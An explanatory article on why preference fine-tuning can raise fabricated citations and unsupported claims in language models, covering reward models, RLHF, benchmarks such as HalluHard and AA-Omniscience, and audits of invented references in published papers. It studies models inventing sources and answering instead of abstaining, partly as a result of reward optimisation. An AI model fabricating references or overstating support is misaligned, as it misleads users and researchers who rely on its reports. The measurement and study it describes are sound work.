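# Why fine-tuning on human feedback can increase fabricated citations and unsupported claims, and the rewards designed to prevent it

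## How models are fine-tuned on feedback, and what counts as fabrication

When a user asks a language model for a source it cannot supply, the model can say that it knows of none or invent a plausible reference. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking three widely used chatbots in May 2025, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it 2002. DeepSeek's model gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Meta's Llama gave a third title, a third university and the year 2007. The dissertation dates from 2001 and has none of these titles. All three models could have said they didn't know, and nothing in the wording of their answers would warn a reader that they were wrong.

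Researchers usually call made-up claims from a chatbot "hallucination", a word that covers several different faults. How often a chatbot makes things up or declines to answer depends partly on the training it gets after it has learned to produce fluent text.

### From base model to chatbot

Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, adjusting it until it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) well from the tokens before it. The resulting base model only continues text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" because that extends the pattern.

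Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained model to answer prompts by imitating example answers, which people write or, often now, other models generate. The objective is still next-token prediction, but only the answer's tokens count toward the loss. The classic example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI system whose recipe later systems built on. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned it on about 13,000 prompts with answers from contractors.

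After imitation, the next step requires people only to pick the better of two answers, which they can do even if they couldn't write a good one themselves. The contractors, or labelers, saw a prompt with between four and nine answers from the model and ranked them. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so 33,000 prompts produced many times that number of comparisons. Two labelers agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time. When helpfulness conflicted with other aims, Ouyang and colleagues gave helpfulness priority in the training data. They told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

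From these comparisons developers train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. It is itself a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one number instead of a next token. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $A$ and $B$ with rewards $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$, the probability that a labeler prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

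If two answers have equal rewards, the probability that a labeler prefers either one is one half. A lead of one point raises the probability for the higher-scoring answer to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. In an experiment that split InstructGPT's labelers into groups, reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by labelers whose data they were trained on, and 70% of those made by a held-out group. The labelers agreed with each other about as often.

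The formula has no term for truth, so a true answer scores higher than a false one only to the extent that labelers preferred true answers. Lambert notes in *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation* that the reward is at best correlated with the quality developers want.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The model in training, now called the policy, generates answers to fresh prompts; the reward model scores them; and an algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well. A frozen copy of the model from before this step, the reference model, acts as an anchor. The policy $\pi$ maximises

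$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward, and the second is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, so it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. The larger $\beta$ is, the closer the policy stays to its starting point and the less it can change to increase the reward. The whole procedure, from comparisons to reinforcement learning, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

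This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

For two answers to the same prompt, fine-tuning therefore multiplies the odds of the first against the second by $e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$. Suppose one answer contains an invented reference, the other states that no reference is available, and the reward model scores the invention one point higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of the invention rise about sevenfold; with $\beta = 0.1$, they rise by a factor of about 22,000. If the admission scores one point higher, the odds of the invention fall by the same factors. Real training runs only approximate this solution, in which the reward reweights answers the reference model could already give, either toward fabrication or away from it.

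### Algorithms, and rewards that check the answer

Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO samples answers from the current policy and makes their tokens more likely when the reward is higher than the value model, a second trained network, had predicted. It clips the updates to keep the policy from moving too far in one step.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, does not use a value model. It samples several answers to the same prompt and credits each with its reward minus the group's average reward. This difference is usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

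Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on stored pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model and, in its basic form, without generating new answers during training. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, each measured against the reference model, and so aims at the same KL-penalised objective as reinforcement learning with a reward model.

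PPO and GRPO work with any reward. Since late 2024, developers have relied heavily on correctness rewards, which compare the model's final answer with a known one and don't use human preferences. In Lambert's example, the model must sum all primes below 20. A program extracts the number at the end of the response and assigns a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests. Developers use these rewards to train reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Many of those training runs omit the KL penalty.

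A learned reward can score responses on any subject, including ones where nobody has checked the facts, but it inherits the labelers' mistakes. A correctness reward is much harder to exploit, but it can be used only where there is a known answer or a test. In its simplest form, it scores only the final answer, so a false statement in the reasoning doesn't lower the reward if the final answer is correct.

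Most current chatbots have been trained in both ways. DeepSeek's R1, for instance, ended its training with a stage that mixed correctness rewards for reasoning problems with learned rewards for general ones. As of 2026, some developers train a set of specialist models and then distil them into one. Researchers can therefore seldom trace a fault in a released chatbot to one stage of its training.

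### Four things that go by one name

The dissertation example can be varied to show the faults that "hallucination" runs together.

| Fault | Example | What a checker must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fabricated citation | A reference to Kalai's "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", 2005 | Look for the work and find that it does not exist |
| Real citation that does not support the sentence | The real 2001 dissertation, cited for a theorem it does not contain | Read the work |
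| Unsupported claim | "Kalai finished in 2001", from a model told to rely on a web page that gives no date | Compare the sentence with the page |
| False claim | "Kalai finished in 2005" | Find out what happened |

The unsupported claim in the table is true. A model can also report a source faithfully and still state a falsehood if the source is wrong.

Some fabricated citations are entirely invented. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), a study of invented references in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, reports one attributed to "John Smith and Jane Doe" on avatars in virtual environments. The citation gives a real journal, a volume and page numbers, but the journal never published the article. Perhaps more often, a fabricated citation combines real details, each plausible on its own, into a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. *Do Deployment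 Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes real-sounding surnames from the right field recombined into author lists that match no paper, plausible venues attached to titles they never published, and titles that nearly paraphrase those of existing papers.

Definitions of a fabricated citation differ in borderline cases. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking references, treats a citation as a set of fields (title, authors, link or identifier, venue and year) and counts it as hallucinated if no authoritative source matches all the essential ones. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of the computing-education literature, uses a stricter standard. It requires that repeated manual searches find no matching publication and that the reference contain information that is demonstrably made up. Both exclude references that are merely incomplete. A real paper cited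 with a garbled author list could be classed either way. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) sorts errors by field because what an auditor should do depends on which field is wrong and whether anyone can verify the error. In the narrow sense, a fabricated citation is a reference to a work, case or page that does not exist, so a real paper cited with the wrong year is an ordinary citation error.

A reference can also be correct in every detail and point to a real paper that does not support the sentence citing it. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a paper on assessing student dissertations, gives this problem its own level in a scale of severity. CiteTracer, a framework by Li and colleagues for detecting invented citations, separates two checks. *MuninAI* (2026), which credits them with the distinction, words the checks as "does this source exist?" and "does it support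 the claim?". A lookup in a bibliographic database can largely answer the first question. The second requires a reader, human or machine, who understands both texts, and passing one check is not evidence of passing the other.

### Against the document or against the world

Claims without citations can sometimes be checked against evidence the user supplied. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of a text about a friend called Hill and gets a summary about Lucas. A reader can spot the mistake by comparing the summary with the text, without any outside knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues used "hallucination" only for this kind of error, in which a model makes up information in a task whose output should contain only information from the input. They tested separately whether claims about the world were true.

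An answer can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the text. Whether that is a fault depends on the task. A lawyer who wants a contract summarised needs the model to stick to the contract, including its mistakes, while someone asking a general question wants the truth.

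Checking a claim against a document is easier than checking it against the world, because the evidence is at hand. Checking against the world requires an authority on what is true, which *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) calls an external oracle. For this reason, that paper and the benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) both argue for keeping the term "hallucination" separate from "factuality". Zhang and colleagues instead define hallucination to include every statement that nobody can verify, though they concede that many researchers would exempt some of these, such as a proposal for a research paper.

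The technical terms do not settle what counts as fabrication either. "Intrinsic" hallucination fairly consistently means contradicting the prompt or the supplied text. Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" hallucination to mean contradicting the training data or external reality. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a tool for scoring factual accuracy, uses the term for adding information that is not in the prompt, which may well be true and even useful. Comparing two figures for extrinsic hallucination therefore requires checking whether both measure falsehoods.

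### Base models already fabricate

All of these faults can arise without human feedback. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained base model will produce some kinds of errors even if its training text contains none.

Their argument turns generation into a yes-or-no problem. Take the plausible texts of some kind and divide them into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$. Then draw a text, half the time from the training distribution and half the time at random from the errors, and ask whether it is valid. Any base model can serve as a classifier for this test: call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If the classifier is wrong at a rate $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid"), then the share of errors in what the model generates satisfies

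$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The fraction is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, where 364 dates are wrong and one is right. The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and they argue that pretraining leaves it small. That leaves the classifier's error rate, which has to be high for facts that follow no pattern, because other birthdays don't help the model predict one it has not seen. In the simplest version of the result, the share of invented answers is at least about the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, we should expect the base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

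The bound would not apply to a model that answered "I don't know" to everything, but such a model would predict text very poorly, and pretraining rewards accurate prediction.

The theory explains invented birthdays well, but it explains invented versions of much-cited papers less well. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the earlier paper that established the result for one-off facts, points out that references to books and articles tend to appear more than once in training data, and that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to make a model invent such facts. A model may still garble them because it has fitted the data poorly, which Kalai and colleagues list as a separate source of error.

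A fabricated reference from a fine-tuned chatbot is not by itself evidence against the fine-tuning, because the base model might have produced it too. Measuring how much fabrication each stage of fine-tuning adds or removes requires asking the model the same questions before and after that stage.

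## Measuring fabrication, and how often it happens now

A model's fabrication rate depends heavily on the questions and how the answers are scored. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models, even without web access, hallucinated only about 1% of the time on LongFact, a benchmark of questions that call for long answers on well-documented topics. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure and reports an average of 72% for GPT-5 on its own benchmark, which has harder questions and requires a source for each factual claim.

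Both numbers may be correct. A comparison is fair only if the questions and the scoring are the same, and readers need to know which fault the score measures. The easiest fault to check for is a reference to a work that does not exist.

### Does the cited work exist, and are its details right?

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, describe a typical checker. Their program splits each reference into title, authors, venue and year. It looks up the title in DBLP (a computer-science bibliography) and Google Scholar, then on the open web. If it finds nothing, a language model splits the reference again, in case the first attempt garbled the title. The program accepts the reference if the closest title it found is more than 90% similar, measured by how many characters would have to change for the two titles to match.

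This works well on lists that a model has just written. Xu and colleagues hand-checked 400 references that the program had rejected from such lists, and 392 were invalid. It works much less well on published papers, where nearly all references are real, so false alarms outnumber correct flags even though they are rare. The program flagged 2,530 of the 2.2 million references in conference papers. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking them and found that 1,301 were genuine works, 490 were websites and other non-academic sources, and only 739 were invalid. An automated count of "suspected" fabrications in published work can therefore be several times too high.

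The measured fabrication rate also depends on the cut-off for a match. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) scores each match out of 100, with 60 points for the title and 20 each for authors and year, and counts a reference as real only if it scores at least 80. Of 75 checked references that scored between 65 and 79, 71 were real. The paper's headline rates count references in that range as hallucinations, so the rates are somewhat too high.

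Looking up a reference is a much more reliable way to check that it is real than asking a language model. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models with web search enabled 100 references each, half of them invalid. The models averaged 38% correct, which is worse than guessing.

Once a work is known to exist, the next check is whether the reference describes it correctly. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for a full entry for each in BibTeX, the format that reference managers use. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries had no errors.

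Errors in those entries cluster. With about eight scored fields per entry, fewer than a quarter of the entries would have been fully correct if errors fell at random. Rao and Callison-Burch found that some entries had a single wrong field, such as a page number, while others had the title, authors and venue all wrong together because the model had described some other paper. An entry for the wrong paper is the more serious fault, because a checker that verifies only that the cited work exists would pass it.

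### Does the work support the sentence?

Fan and colleagues automated this check with a judge that opens the source. *HalluHard* has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and each prompt tells the model under test to cite its sources. Outside coding, the judge extracts individual claims, searches for the cited work, reads the full text where it can (including PDFs), and judges the reference and the content separately. A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check.

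One of their examples is a claim that SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper exists and the citation is correct, but according to the paper, the benchmark's questions must have answers that do not change over time.

On the research questions, the percentages of claims that failed each test were as follows.

| Model | Web search | Bad reference | Content not supported |
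| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | off | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | on | 6.4 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | off | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | on | 7.0 | 29.5 |

Search removed roughly four fifths of the bad references in both models. It did much less to reduce unsupported claims, especially in GPT-5.2, where half the claims still went beyond what the cited paper supported. One likely reason is that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, so they cited papers they had not read. Checking only whether the cited papers existed would have turned up few errors in either model.

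Averaged over all four subjects, search cut the hallucination rate from 60% to 30% for Opus 4.5 and from 54% to 38% for GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with search on legal questions. In the three subjects that require citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on, partly because models repeated their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later answers.

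People also find these judgements harder than existence checks. Two postgraduate annotators needed about ten hours for some 120 claims and agreed with each other on content 92.5% of the time. The judge agreed with their consensus 87.9% of the time. These agreement figures are rough because there were so few claims, all from one subject.

### What share of the claims is supported?

Most answers have no citations to follow. The usual approach is to split the answer into atomic claims and check each against some body of evidence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, argued for this unit because a sentence is too large: 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in their data mixed supported and unsupported information. If an answer $y$ contains the claims $A(y)$ and the evidence supports $S(y)$ of them, then

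$$\text{FActScore} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S(y)}{|A(y)|}\right], \quad \text{averaged over the prompts the model answers.}$$

Min and colleagues measured factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that a source supports. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based Perplexity AI 71.5%. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the people most often mentioned in training text to 16% for the rarest, and all three systems were less accurate towards the end of an answer than at the start. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version, which came within two percentage points of the human score.

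A model can raise its FActScore without learning any new facts. It can write two safe claims instead of thirty, which raises precision, or decline to write about obscure people, which removes those prompts from the average. ChatGPT declined 14% of the time and InstructGPT almost never, so their scores cover slightly different sets of people. Min and colleagues point out both problems and leave recall, the share of relevant facts that the answer includes, to later work.

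Wei and colleagues took that up in 2024 with LongFact and its automatic checker, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). SAFE has a language model extract the claims and write Google queries for each one, up to five in a row, then decide from the results whether the claim holds. The score, called F1 at K, adds a recall term that needs no list of all relevant facts. It simply assumes that a good answer contains $K$ supported claims:

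$$P = \frac{S(y)}{|A(y)|}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S(y)}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}.$$

An answer with no supported claims scores zero.

The choice of $K$ can reverse a ranking. Suppose one answer makes 20 claims, all supported, and another makes 80, 64 of them supported. The short answer has the higher FActScore, 100% to 80%. With $K = 64$, the short answer has a recall of only 20/64 and scores 0.48, while the long one scores 0.89 despite its 16 unsupported claims. With $K = 20$, the short answer again scores higher, 1.00 to 0.89. The LongFact results in *HalluLens* show the same effect in real models. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but scored 73.5 at $K = 64$. GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 at $K = 64$ and 66.4 at $K = 178$ on the same answers. Choosing $K$ therefore means deciding how much a model ought to write, and reports of F1 at K should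 also give precision.

Fan and colleagues note that SAFE reads only the snippets a search returns, so it can mark a true claim as unsupported when the evidence is in a table further down the page, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous. SAFE agreed with their annotators on content 81.8% of the time, six percentage points less often than the judge that reads full texts.

FActScore and SAFE also treat every claim as checkable, which is reasonable for biographies but much less so for advice or opinion. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) counts only verifiable claims. A follow-up paper, *VeriFastScore* (2025), defines a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with whatever details of time and place a reader needs to identify it, and that a reliable outside source could confirm. This definition includes "The dissertation dates from 2001" but excludes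 "The dissertation is a pleasure to read."

VeriScore then looks for evidence through a search engine and combines precision and recall as F1 at K does. According to *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses the metric, $K$ is the median number of supported claims across all the models' answers in a given domain. This avoids choosing $K$ by hand, but it makes each model's score depend on which other models are in the comparison. Adding a few models that produce many supported claims can raise $K$, which lowers the scores of answers with fewer supported claims than the new $K$. Song and colleagues scored 16 models and found that a model's result on one kind of task, such as biographies, did not necessarily carry over to another, so a model being trained for medical questions should be tested on medical questions.

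### Does the model abstain when it does not know?

The long-answer scores handle abstention badly. FActScore doesn't count it, and F1 at K gives it the same zero as an entirely false answer. Abstentions are easier to count on short questions with one right answer. The main current benchmark of this kind is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models get no tools and are told in the prompt that abstaining is better than answering wrongly.

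With $c$ correct answers, $p$ partly correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ abstentions, they report

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

The hallucination rate leaves every question the model got right out of its denominator, so it measures how often the model gives a false answer when it lacks the correct one, rather than how often a user will see a false answer.

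| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right, wrong, abstained | 60, 30, 10 | 40, 6, 54 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 40% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 30% | 6% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempts | 33% | 13% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of those not correct) | 75% | 10% |
| Index | 30 | 34 |

Model A is more accurate than Model B but looks far worse on hallucination. B comes out slightly ahead on the index, which subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. A would come out ahead if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about five sixths of the credit for a right one.

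In that example B at least makes fewer errors, but a model can also have a lower hallucination rate while making more errors. A model with 90 right answers, 8 wrong ones and 2 abstentions has a rate of 80%. One with 40 right, 30 wrong and 30 abstentions has a rate of 50%, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. The rate is useful for studying whether training has taught a model to abstain. For choosing a model to rely on, the share of all questions answered wrongly is the better first measure.

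At the benchmark's launch in November 2025, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore answered about 49 of every 100 questions incorrectly, despite being told to abstain if unsure. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right but had a hallucination rate of 26%, or about 22 wrong answers in 100. A program that abstained from every question would score zero on the index. Only three of the 36 models scored higher, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8.

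Models have improved a great deal since. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on the index, the highest in the autumn 2026 table, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Scores on the published and secret questions agree almost perfectly across 86 models, so there is little sign that developers have trained on the public set.

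Two of the leaders resemble the invented models A and B. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. With an index of 46, it must have answered about 22 questions in 100 wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon's published hallucination rate is 11%, which together with its index implies about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions.

### Fabricated references from 2023 to 2026

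Studies report rates of invented references from nearly zero to 95%, but the results conflict less than they seem to when grouped by date and task.

| Study | Models | Task | Invented or invalid references |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walters and Wilder (2023) | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Short literature reviews on 42 topics | 55% and 18% |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 models released December 2024 to September 2025 | Lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in computer science | 14% to 95% |
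| Naser | 10 small or open-weight models | "Recent" or "seminal" references in four fields | 11% to 57% |
| Fan and colleagues | GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Research questions with citations | 28% and 39% without search, 6% and 7% with it |

The latest evidence comes from repeating the oldest test, in which Walters and Wilder tried to find all 636 works that ChatGPT cited. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, included it among 50 well-known findings about language models that they retested on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Given the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, though some models still did. The biologist and blogger Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, reads their chart as showing that the best current models invent few or no references.

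Queen and Zou classify the finding as "expired", meaning the trend across models has fallen to a fifth or less of the original effect. For a starting rate of 55%, that is 11% or lower. Individual models can still show the effect strongly after a finding has expired.

Model age explains part of the difference. The newest model Xu and colleagues tested came out a year before the newest in Queen and Zou's panel. But newer models do not always have lower fabrication rates. In Naser's audit, the rate for OpenAI's small model fell from 45% (GPT-4o mini) to 11% (GPT-5 mini), while the rate for Anthropic's rose from 49% (Claude Haiku 3.5) to 57% (Haiku 4.5).

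GPT-4 invented 18% of its references in 2023, while GPT-5 invented 51% in Xu and colleagues' test. The task probably explains the difference; the models' age cannot, because the newer model did worse. Xu and colleagues' prompt demanded a fixed number of references in a rigid format, so a model that could recall only twelve relevant papers but had to supply thirty would have to invent the rest or pad the list. A model writing a short review can stop at the works it can recall. Naser's results fit this explanation, since the two GPT-5 models had the lowest fabrication rates and gave at most about half as many references as any other model. When Naser put the same topics to the ten models without asking for references, as a control, none produced a formal citation.

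Search tools also matter, but the evidence is mixed. In *HalluHard*, Fan and colleagues found that search cut bad references by about four fifths, while Xu and colleagues found no consistent effect. Xu's team turned on search together with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, through a third-party platform, so their comparison is weak evidence about search alone. Fan's team used each developer's own search tool, which is closer to what most users have.

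Nearly every study also finds more fabrication on obscure subjects. Linardon and colleagues, whose 2025 experiment Naser summarises, found that GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression and 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. In Xu and colleagues' data, 28% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025, the year about which the models had seen least. The rate of invalid references for DeepSeek's model, the best of the 13 overall, ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in a miscellaneous category. Search narrows this gap but does not close it. The three search-enabled models in Rao and Callison-Burch's test were 27.7 percentage points less accurate on papers from 2025 and 2026 than on famous older ones.

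Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about made-up artworks and papers, and about real but little-known ones. The models often declined to answer about the made-up items and guessed about the real ones. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where a little-known paper leaves enough of a trace to prompt a guess and an invented one leaves none. A test that uses only fictitious items will therefore overstate how well a model abstains.

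Queen and Zou also found that hallucination in niche domains and invented names of software packages have declined since the original studies but still occur. Current leading models rarely invent references when asked about a broad topic. The older rates are still a reasonable warning for small models, obscure topics, or requests for a set number of sources.

### Invented references in published papers

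The number of invented references in papers rose while the best models were improving. The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the archives arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN (mainly social science and law) and PubMed Central (published biomedical articles).

One study counted references whose titles matched nothing in the large bibliographic databases or on Google Scholar. It took the rate before ChatGPT's release as the normal level of typing and indexing errors, and attributed the excess after that to language models. This method estimates how many references were fabricated without identifying which ones. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. Extending the trend to December gave an estimate of 146,932 hallucinated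 citations for 2025.

That total is an estimate, since the last four months are projected and it would also include any rise in unmatched titles after 2022 that had another cause. Still, the link to language models is fairly well supported. Rates are higher in fields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and in individual papers with more of these signs. The method misses invented references that have real titles, so the authors consider their figure a lower bound.

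A separate audit of biomedical papers, by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*, found a much lower rate. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that the audit checked 97.1 million references that had a DOI or PubMed number and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. That is about one in 24,000, compared with one in 370 for PubMed Central in Zhao and colleagues' August 2025 figure. The Lancet count spans several years, most of them with lower rates, and invented references are presumably less likely to have a valid identifier. These differences may not fully explain the sixty-fold gap, so although both audits found a rise, the rate in biomedicine remains uncertain.

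*HalluCitation Matters* (2026) counted 20 papers with hallucinated citations at the main language-processing conferences in 2024 and 275 in 2025, an increase from 0.28% of papers to 2.59%. Xu and colleagues found at least one invalid reference in 1.61% of 2025 papers at eight machine learning and security conferences, up from an average of 0.89% over the previous five years.

The number of invented references in print can rise even as models' fabrication rates fall, because it is the product of how many references models supply, what share of them is invented, and what share of those gets past authors and reviewers. If the invented share drops from 18% to 3% while people take ten times as many references from models, the total still grows by two thirds. Zhao and colleagues date the steepest rise to mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared, and suggest that tools that search the literature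 and assemble citations came into wide use then. Many authors also use older or cheaper models than the top-ranked ones.

Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025, and papers from that summer still relied on models from 2024 and early 2025. Their audit therefore cannot show whether the models that did well in Queen and Zou's test have since reversed the trend.

The third factor, checking, is weak. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 41.5% of the 94 researchers with usable answers admitted to pasting in references without checking them, and 76.7% of the reviewers did not inspect reference lists thoroughly. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent citations get through arXiv's moderation. They also found that, in bioRxiv preprints later published in journals, 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there after peer review. Publishers rarely act afterwards. According to The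 Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* (2026), 98.4% of the affected papers in the Lancet audit had drawn no response from their publishers. Most of the increase comes from papers in which only a small fraction of the references fail to match, so a handful of careless authors can't be the whole cause.

Invented references that get published also make the existence check less reliable. Google Scholar creates an entry for a work when other papers cite it, even if nobody has a copy. Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of these entries correspond to no real publication. Their procedure accepts a title if several papers cite it consistently, so it will accept a fabricated one once enough authors copy it.

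## Did preference training raise the rate? Comparing models before and after

To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers have to compare checkpoints, which are copies of a single model saved at successive points in its training. Newer models fabricate less than older ones on many tests, but this is weak evidence about preference training, because a new model usually differs from its predecessor in its base model, its data and every later training stage.

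Three checkpoints are enough: after pretraining, after SFT and after RLHF. If $H$ is the fabrication rate on a fixed set of prompts, then

$$H_{\text{RLHF}} - H_{\text{base}} = (H_{\text{SFT}} - H_{\text{base}}) + (H_{\text{RLHF}} - H_{\text{SFT}}).$$

The effect of preference training is the change in the fabrication rate between the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) checkpoint and the preference-trained model. SFT, which trains the model to imitate example answers, can move the rate in the opposite direction, so a study that leaves out the SFT checkpoint may attribute to preference training an increase or decrease that SFT caused.

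Researchers also have to hold answer length fixed, or at least report it. Suppose each claim a model makes has an independent 2.7% chance of being fabricated. An answer with three claims has an 8% chance of containing a fabrication, and an answer with seven claims has a 17% chance. Preference training often makes answers longer, so the share of answers with a fabrication can double while the share of fabricated claims stays the same. Both figures matter, because readers of the longer answers do encounter more fabrications.

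The base model is the hardest of the three to test because it only continues text, so a fair test starts with a few worked examples.

### InstructGPT: better than GPT-3, worse than the SFT model

The InstructGPT experiment included all three checkpoints. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers mark whether each answer contained a hallucination on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising, where the prompt supplies everything the answer should contain. The paper mainly compares InstructGPT, which hallucinated 21% of the time, with the base model, GPT-3, which hallucinated 41% of the time. It shows the SFT model's rate only as a bar in a chart, but OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced the models, gave numbers for every stage, combined across three model sizes.

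| | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed-domain hallucination (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

SFT cut the hallucination rate by about four fifths, and RLHF then more than doubled it. InstructGPT's rate is 17.2% in the post and 21% in the paper, both far above the SFT model's. RLHF appears to have halved hallucination only if InstructGPT is compared with GPT-3. The effect of preference training should be measured against the SFT model, because RLHF started from it.

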